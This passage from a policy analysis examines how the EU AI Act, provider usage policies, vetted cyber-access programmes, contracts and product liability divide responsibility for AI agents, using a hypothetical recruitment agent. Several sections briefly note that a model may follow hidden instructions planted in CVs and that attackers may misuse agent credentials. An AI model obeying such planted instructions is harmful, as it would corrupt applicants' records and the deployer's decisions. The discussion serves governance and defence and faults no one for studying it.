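The guidelines do not appear to be final. The consultation on them ran until July 23, 2026, and in September the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described them as drafts. There was no sign of an adopted version by early December. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

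### The recruitment agent

The firm in the original example is both the system provider and the deployer, so it has the duties of both. Nannini and colleagues place recruitment agents under point 4(a) of Annex III, which makes them high-risk.

The agent is high-risk both before and after the firm changes its settings, and the recruiter's approval at launch doesn't lower the class. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect classification because it doesn't change the system's purpose. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the listed fields, but not if they profile people. An agent that ranks applicants by their CVs almost certainly profiles them.

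Write access doesn't raise the class either, since there is no higher one short of a ban. What changes is the work that the firm has to do to comply:

- **Conformity.** The firm must check whether its original assessment covered an agent that changes records and rejects people unattended. If it did not, the change is probably a substantial modification, and the firm may need to repeat the assessment.
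- **Oversight.** Without approval of each email, the firm needs another effective way to supervise the agent. It could hold rejections until noon and have a recruiter check some of them. If five of sixty decisions were wrong, a recruiter who checked six at random would have about a 42% chance of seeing at least one of the five.
- **Security.** Article 15 requires protection against people who try to manipulate the system, and defences that were adequate for a read-only agent may not be enough for one that can change records.
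- **Documentation.** The firm must keep its technical documentation up to date and available to the authorities for ten years. Annex IV, which lists the contents, includes how the system interacts with outside software.

Nannini and colleagues also list Article 22 of the GDPR, on automated decisions, among the rules for recruitment agents. The article matters much more when no recruiter takes part in a rejection.

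The documentation is the closest thing to the inventory that a model provider lacks. In it, a conscientious firm would record that the agent can write to the applicant database and that rejections go out without approval. But the firm keeps the file, and an authority sees it only on request.

### Which facts reach whom

The table covers the main events for an agent the firm built and one it bought. It assumes that the duties already apply, that the firm is still a deployer of the bought agent, and that the company that trained the model supplies only the model.

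| Event | Agent the firm built | Agent the firm bought | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gains write access | No notice outside the firm | Vendor, if relevant to its monitoring | No notice |
| The firm removes approval | No notice outside the firm | Vendor, if relevant to its monitoring | No notice |
| The firm finds that normal use puts people's rights at risk | Authority, immediately | Vendor and authority, without undue delay | No notice |
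| The firm identifies a serious incident | Authority, normally within 15 days | Vendor immediately, then the authority | No notice |
| An authority asks for documents or logs | Authority | Authority, from the vendor or the firm | No notice |

"No notice" means that Articles 25 to 27 don't require notice. The model provider may still find out. For example, a tool call that changes a record passes through the provider's API, and the firm may ask for help after an incident. A vendor investigating why its agent rejected qualified people will want to know whether the model was at fault, and it can use its agreement under Article 25(4) to ask. When it asks, it will probably have to explain what the agent was connected to.

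That could take a long time. Suppose the firm launches a new agent in January 2028, on July 1 gives it write access and removes approval, and on November 1 discovers that it has been rejecting people with career breaks. At sixty applications a night, the agent would have processed more than 7,000 by then. The authority would first hear of the agent's new powers four months after the change, and only if the firm's report mentioned them, and the firm would not have to report anything if it never noticed the pattern.

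If the model provider also sells the recruitment agent under its own name, however, it is the vendor in the table and receives the notices in that column. As system provider, it could also write instructions that require customers to report changes in tools and approval settings. It does not have this role for agents that other companies build on its API.

### How far the duties fill the gap

Article 26 covers only high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their purpose or by the product they belong to, not by what they can access. A recruitment agent that can only read CVs is therefore high-risk, while an accounting agent that can pay invoices from a company's bank account without approval usually is not. Most of the common types of agent that Nannini and colleagues describe are high-risk only in special cases. When it proposed the Act in 2021, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems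 would fall outside all of its risk categories, but the estimate is weak evidence about agents today because it predates companies connecting language models to their mailboxes and databases.

Even if Article 26 had been in force during the two large thefts described earlier, it would probably not have required Salesloft's customers to monitor Drift, or Binance to keep logs of its internal AI tool. Drift was a chat agent for company websites, and Binance's tool helped its staff. Nothing in the accounts of either theft suggests a use listed in Annex III. Other laws on cybersecurity and data protection may have required both the monitoring and the logs. For ordinary systems, deployers' duties under the AI Act are to support their staff's understanding of AI, to avoid prohibited practices and, in some cases, to disclose that they use AI.

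Deployers of high-risk agents rely on instructions that the vendor wrote before it knew which tools would exist. Article 13 does not require these instructions to list permitted tools. If the calendar supplier adds a tool for cancelling interviews and the instructions don't mention it, they don't forbid it, and the firm's monitoring, which follows the instructions, may not cover it. The Act requires vendors to consider foreseeable misuse, including misuse resulting from interaction with other systems, but a vendor that expects customers to add tools may not know which ones.

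A vendor could permit only the tools it has tested, though customers would have to wait for it to approve each new one. It could also write instructions that refer to what tools do instead of their names, for example that a person must approve any action that changes an applicant's record or contacts an applicant. That rule would cover the cancellation tool from the day it appeared, but the firm would still have to notice the tool, and the vendor would still not know the firm had it.

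Incident reports also can't show how common a dangerous configuration is. If a vendor receives 12 reports of altered records in a year, it knows that its agents can fail this way. It doesn't know whether 200 customers have given them write access or 2,000, so it can't tell a serious flaw from a rare accident. A model provider would know even less, because nobody has to forward the reports to it.

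A good reply to these criticisms is that the Act gives duties about context to the companies that know the context. According to Recital 93, deployers are best placed to understand how a system will be used and whom it may affect. The recruitment firm knows which database is live, and it can revoke a credential or restore approval within minutes. A model provider with the same facts could not tell whether sixty unattended rejections a night were reckless or well supervised. If every deployer had to send the provider a list of connected systems, the combined lists would also be very useful to thieves, and some deployers would have to reveal trade secrets.

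This reply is largely convincing for harm to an individual applicant, because the firm can prevent a wrongful rejection and the Act makes the firm responsible. It is less convincing for risks that arise from many deployments at once, because no single deployer can estimate how many agents are exposed to a new attack or warn their owners. The reply also depends on deployers knowing their own agents, which they do not always do.

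The division of duties also doesn't prevent deployers from telling the model provider their agents' permission scopes and approval settings, which would let it estimate the scale of such an attack. The recruitment firm will have to document this information anyway from December 2027, so sharing it would take little extra work, but the AI Act doesn't require anyone to document it for the accounting agent with access to the bank account.

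## Contracts, customer vetting and liability

A model provider can ask in a contract for information that the AI Act doesn't require a deployer to give. It can also make customers promise to run their agents in a certain way, or to pay for the harm if they don't. Most API customers make promises but disclose very little. Customers who want fewer restrictions on security work disclose more, but mainly about their organisation, staff and purpose, and much less about the systems their agents can reach.

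### Usage policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its models, including customers who get them through a cloud company. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. This version makes customers responsible for what their agents do "through tools, browsers, or connected systems".

Anthropic's policy is stricter than the AI Act on human review of hiring decisions. Before anyone acts on a model's recommendation to advance or reject a candidate, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it. The employer must also tell the candidate that it used AI. The Act's oversight rules don't require a person to approve every hiring decision, and they don't apply until December 2027. If the recruitment firm's agent runs on Claude, the firm broke Anthropic's policy as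 soon as it let the agent reject candidates without human review.

Anthropic might never find out about the breach, because the approval step was in the firm's own software and the policy doesn't require customers to report their settings. Anthropic would have to infer the breach from traffic or hear about it from someone else. It could then warn the firm, limit its use of the models, or suspend or end its access.

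How well this deters a customer depends on the chance of detection. If the firm saves €20,000 a year by dropping the review and would lose €200,000 from a suspension, breaking the rule pays as long as the yearly chance of getting caught is below 10%.

For machines that could injure someone, Anthropic's policy requires the equipment or a separate controller to enforce limits on speed, force or dose, whatever the model outputs. A narrow credential similarly limits what an agent can do in a database, but the policy has no equivalent rule for software agents. Anthropic could add one, though it would have as much trouble checking compliance as it does with human review.

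### Vetted access for security and biology

Anthropic lets customers look for flaws in a computer system only if its owner has agreed. Requests can be identical with or without the owner's permission, which may be in a contract that the model never processes. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore block some security work by default and relax their safeguards for customers they have vetted.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels of access since October 2026.

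| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis | Authorised penetration testing | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Controls an organisation must confirm | Multi-factor sign-in; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Stronger sign-in, outbound network controls, company-controlled devices, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
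| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; reviewed in depth with the US government |

Applicants also prove their identity and describe their work. A company's internal red team must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. It must also supply evidence of its skill, such as certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register.

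Anthropic can enforce some of the programme's conditions itself. In its developer console, a workspace stays inactive until the workspace's settings for model API keys meet the programme's rules, and a customer that exceeds its user limit loses the special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Anthropic has to rely much more on what the customer tells it about background checks and outbound network controls.

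The listed requirements don't cover which tools the agent will have or what its credentials allow. The seven-day rule applies to keys for Claude. A customer could replace those keys every week while its agent logged in to the company's main database with an administrator password unchanged for five years.

Customers need separate approval to use the programme to serve their own clients, and Anthropic asks them more about the system. A firm whose staff use Claude to do security work for clients must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. A company officer must sign off. Serving clients without this approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

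Applicants for OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* programme, now called Daybreak, describe the defensive work they want to do and the workspace they expect to use, and supply information to help OpenAI verify them. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* adds that applicants must be willing to answer further questions before and after they get access. OpenAI could therefore ask a customer six months later what its agent can reach, but it would have to think to ask.

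Under the terms that OpenAI used in August 2026, the customer warrants that everything on its application form is true and must report material changes. A false answer or a failure to report a change is a material breach, and OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund. The customer must also cover third-party claims that arise from use of its approved access in breach of the terms, and the usual cap on its liability doesn't apply. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt.

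These are strong incentives to tell the truth, but only about what the form asks. If a customer never had to list its agent's tools, connecting a new one doesn't make any of the customer's answers false. The terms also require the customer to report suspected misuse of its approved access immediately. This would help OpenAI if someone stole the customer's model key, but not necessarily if someone stole the key to the customer's payroll system.

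Vetting for biology is at an earlier stage. Anthropic explains in *Expanding support for scientists* that its Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development. The company is setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos models, and has enrolled the first participants. For a laboratory agent, an important question would be whether it can order DNA or operate equipment, because either ability would let it do more than give advice.

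### Audit and notification rights

A contract can also let one company inspect another's records or require notice of certain changes. In regulated industries, the customer usually holds these rights over its supplier. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the outsourcing rules of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). A financial firm must ensure that its supplier discloses developments that could materially affect the service and cooperates with the regulator. The supplier must also give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to relevant data and premises. Technology suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial customers.

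Under such terms, a bank could learn that its model provider was changing how it stores prompts, but the provider wouldn't learn that the bank had given an agent permission to move money. The provider could try to negotiate a clause requiring notice of such permissions, but the bank would have good reasons to refuse, including its customers' confidentiality.

If the bank agreed and then sent a false notice, the provider could end the contract or claim damages once it found out. An auditor could find the error by comparing the notice with the bank's list of credentials. But an annual audit might come eleven months after the change, and someone who widened a permission for a weekend could have narrowed it again by then.

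UK law can also bring suppliers under direct supervision. The Treasury may designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. A designated company must submit annual self-assessments and take part in scenario tests and incident exercises. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues wrote that they expected the Treasury to designate major AI providers by the end of the year. The regime concerns disruption to suppliers' services, so supervisors would learn much more about an outage at a model provider than about the permissions of a bank's agents.

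### The revised Product Liability Directive

The contracts described so far bind only the companies that sign them. A person harmed by an agent may have a claim under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. The directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

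Suppose someone uses an assistant to tidy family photographs, and it deletes them all. The directive covers the destruction of data that isn't used for professional purposes, so the owner could claim against the company that made the assistant. The company that supplied the model could also be liable if the model counts as a defective component. That seems likely, although courts haven't yet decided how the definition applies to a model that runs on its developer's servers.

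The model provider has a defence if the fault was in the assistant's design and not in the model. To use this defence, the provider might need to show that the assistant's maker let the assistant delete files without asking. The provider may not have that information when the photographs disappear, but it could come out in court. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. Logs of permissions and approvals therefore become valuable to both companies, but only after the harm has happened.

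If the assistant's maker had falsely told the model provider that a person approved every deletion, a provider with a defective model would still have to compensate the owner, but it could then try to recover the money from the maker. Companies can't use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person.

The directive would help in few of the cases discussed earlier. It covers death, injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. A wrongful rejection by a recruitment agent normally causes none of these, and discrimination and lost earnings don't trigger liability by themselves. Binance and Salesloft's business customers couldn't claim, since only natural persons can. A company that only configures an agent it bought generally falls outside the directive, unless it substantially modifies the product. Other laws may apply, but Gardhouse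 and colleagues point out that the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue.

### Singapore's framework and NIST's work on identity

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and mainly for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It advises them to limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before launch, to decide where a person must approve its actions, and to test and monitor the agent. It also advises them to train users and to agree with suppliers on who is responsible for what. The recruitment firm's original settings fit this advice well. The framework would impose no penalty if the firm misdescribed those settings to its model provider.

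In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper proposing a project on how companies could use existing standards such as OAuth to identify their agents and control what they are authorised to do. The paper, which created no duties, asked for comments on questions including how to limit an agent's authority and how to trace an action back to the person who delegated it.

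If the recruitment agent had its own identity, separate from any recruiter's account, the applicant database could record which changes the agent made and on whose authority. The firm and the database operator would hold that record, and the model provider would receive it only if one of them sent it.

### The "many hands" problem

Gardhouse and colleagues use the term "many-hands problem" for cases where responsibility, control and knowledge are spread over so many parties that none has a complete view of the risk. With agents, some important parties fall outside the AI Act's main roles. The maker of a tool, such as the recruitment firm's calendar supplier, is neither a model provider nor a system provider, so the Act relies mostly on contracts to make the toolmaker share information.

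Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a company using an agent may not know about a risk that arose further up the supply chain. A supplier may keep the risk confidential for commercial reasons, the supplier may not know about it either, or the risk may arise only when separate parts interact. For example, a model that occasionally follows hidden instructions and a database account that can change records might each seem acceptable to the company responsible for it until someone connects the two.

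The legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor argue that accountability makes sense only if the responsible party has knowledge and control at the same time. A practical test for any division of responsibility is therefore whether the party held responsible could have known the relevant fact and acted on it.

| Fact | Who could know in time | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes follows hidden instructions in CVs | Model provider, by testing | Model provider; the firm, once warned |
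| The agent can change applicants' records | The firm | The firm |
| Nobody approves rejections | The firm | The firm; the model provider, if it finds out |
| The calendar service has a new tool for cancelling interviews | Calendar supplier; the firm, if it checks | Both |
| The same attack is hitting many customers | Whoever monitors traffic across customers | Model provider or cloud company |
| A thief is using the agent's token directly | The connected service; the firm, if it checks the service's logs | Both |

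No company appears in every row. What each party knows can also change, because a firm can check its tools more often and a provider can run better tests. A fair liability test therefore has to be based on what a party could have found out with reasonable effort, because a test based only on what it actually knew would reward parties for not looking.

### Giving more responsibility to model providers

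The US government's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy argued that responsibility for insecure software should shift from its users to the companies best able to prevent harm. Gardhouse and colleagues cite its warning about software makers who pass risks to their customers. They also argue that some risks are best handled in the model. For example, it is more reliable for one provider to train its model not to reproduce sensitive training data than for thousands of customers to each build a filter.

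It would be reasonable to hold the model provider responsible for a model's weak resistance to hidden instructions if competent testing would have revealed the weakness. The recruitment firm can't retrain the model and probably can't run enough attacks to measure the weakness. The provider can do both, and each improvement can protect every customer that uses the new version.

The argument is much weaker for permissions. Suppose a provider had to pay for all the harm its customers' agents cause. It has 1,000 customers, and 250 of them give their agents write access, which causes an average of €4,000 of harm per customer each year, or €1 million in total. If the provider can't tell which customers these are, it has to add €1,000 to every customer's annual bill. A firm that went back to read-only access would prevent €4,000 of harm a year, but its own bill would fall by only €4. Victims would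 be compensated, but the firm would have almost no reason to be careful.

The provider could offer a discount to customers who give their agents read-only access, much as an insurer offers one for a burglar alarm. It would need to verify customers' claims, or careless customers would get the discount too. It could also reduce its exposure by refusing risky customers or blocking whole categories of tool, but that would penalise firms that use the same tools safely.

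### Giving more responsibility to deployers

Anthropic takes the opposite view in its usage policy, which may reflect its commercial interest in selling models. Data protection authorities, which have no such interest, have reached a similar position. Reed and colleagues describe the Dutch tax authority's use of an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of people from certain minorities as suspected benefit fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument on the grounds that an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for acting on its output.

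The recruitment firm clearly passes the test for its own settings. It knew that the agent could change records and that nobody was checking rejections, and it could have changed both settings in minutes. Even if it didn't know how often the model misreads a CV, it could have known that models make mistakes and that a recruiter might catch some of them.

The case is harder when a deployer has taken sensible precautions and a hidden flaw in the model defeats them. Suppose the firm had kept a recruiter in the process, but the model tended to omit forklift licences from its summaries. The recruiter would have approved the rejections in good faith. If the provider had found this flaw in testing and not disclosed it, the firm would be liable for a flaw that only the provider knew about. Reed and colleagues criticise regulation in general on these grounds. They think it often makes the user of an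 AI system liable for risks that the user can neither understand nor control.

Responsibility can also give deployers a reason to avoid information. According to Reed and colleagues, a company that monitors its systems closely produces evidence that regulators can use against it, while one that hardly monitors them can plausibly claim ignorance. This advantage would shrink if regulators punished missing logs as severely as the failures the logs would have shown.

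### Dividing responsibility

Reed and colleagues would keep the company using the agent primarily responsible, and hold others responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, which sells AI services to the kinds of company they discuss, helped fund their research. Gardhouse and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. They accept that no single company can manage all the risks, and argue that the AI Act's division of roles fails when deployers don't get detailed information soon enough or lack the technical means to override an agent.

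This view does best on the test, because it can assign each fact in the table to someone who could have known it. It is weakest when a flawed model is combined with a powerful credential, because the provider and the firm each know half of the problem and can blame each other after an incident. A rule on who pays doesn't solve this in advance. To do that, the provider has to tell customers how often hidden instructions succeed, and the firm has to consider that figure before it widens the agent's access.

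A general exchange of information would go further. The FCA's 2026 Mills Review, quoted by Reed and colleagues, concluded that both the regulator and a firm's customers should be able to find out what an agent did, under what authority and with what result. A model provider can often tell from its records of tool calls what the agent did, but information about the authority and the result usually has to come from the deployer or the connected service. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already collect under the Act.

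Dividing responsibility also costs more to administer than making one party pay. An applicant or a small business can't easily work out which of four suppliers was at fault. The Product Liability Directive deals with this by letting an injured person claim the full amount from any liable company, and the companies then settle the shares among themselves. The same approach could work for other kinds of harm, with the deployer paying first.

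### The objection to concentrating knowledge

One objection to giving model providers more information is that they would learn too much. Nearly all the agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index run on models from three companies. If those companies also collected lists of tools and permissions, each would have a record of its customers' most sensitive systems. A thief could use that record to choose targets, and a government could demand it. Some providers also compete with their customers. The Salesloft theft shows how much damage can follow when one supplier holds access to hundreds of companies' systems.

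Providers can work with much less than a full list of the tools and accounts their customers connect to agents. They could use totals, such as the number of agents that can write data without human approval, to estimate how many customers a new attack might affect, without knowing any database's address or account name. Customers could keep the detailed records themselves, as they can with the monitoring data in Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

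Giving providers only totals addresses the worry about stolen credentials and personal data fairly well, because the provider never holds either. It does less to address concerns about competition and power, since even totals could show a provider which industries are starting to let agents handle payments. Totals would also do little to help a provider warn individual customers, unless it could reach them or send every customer a warning that the customer's own software could check against its settings.
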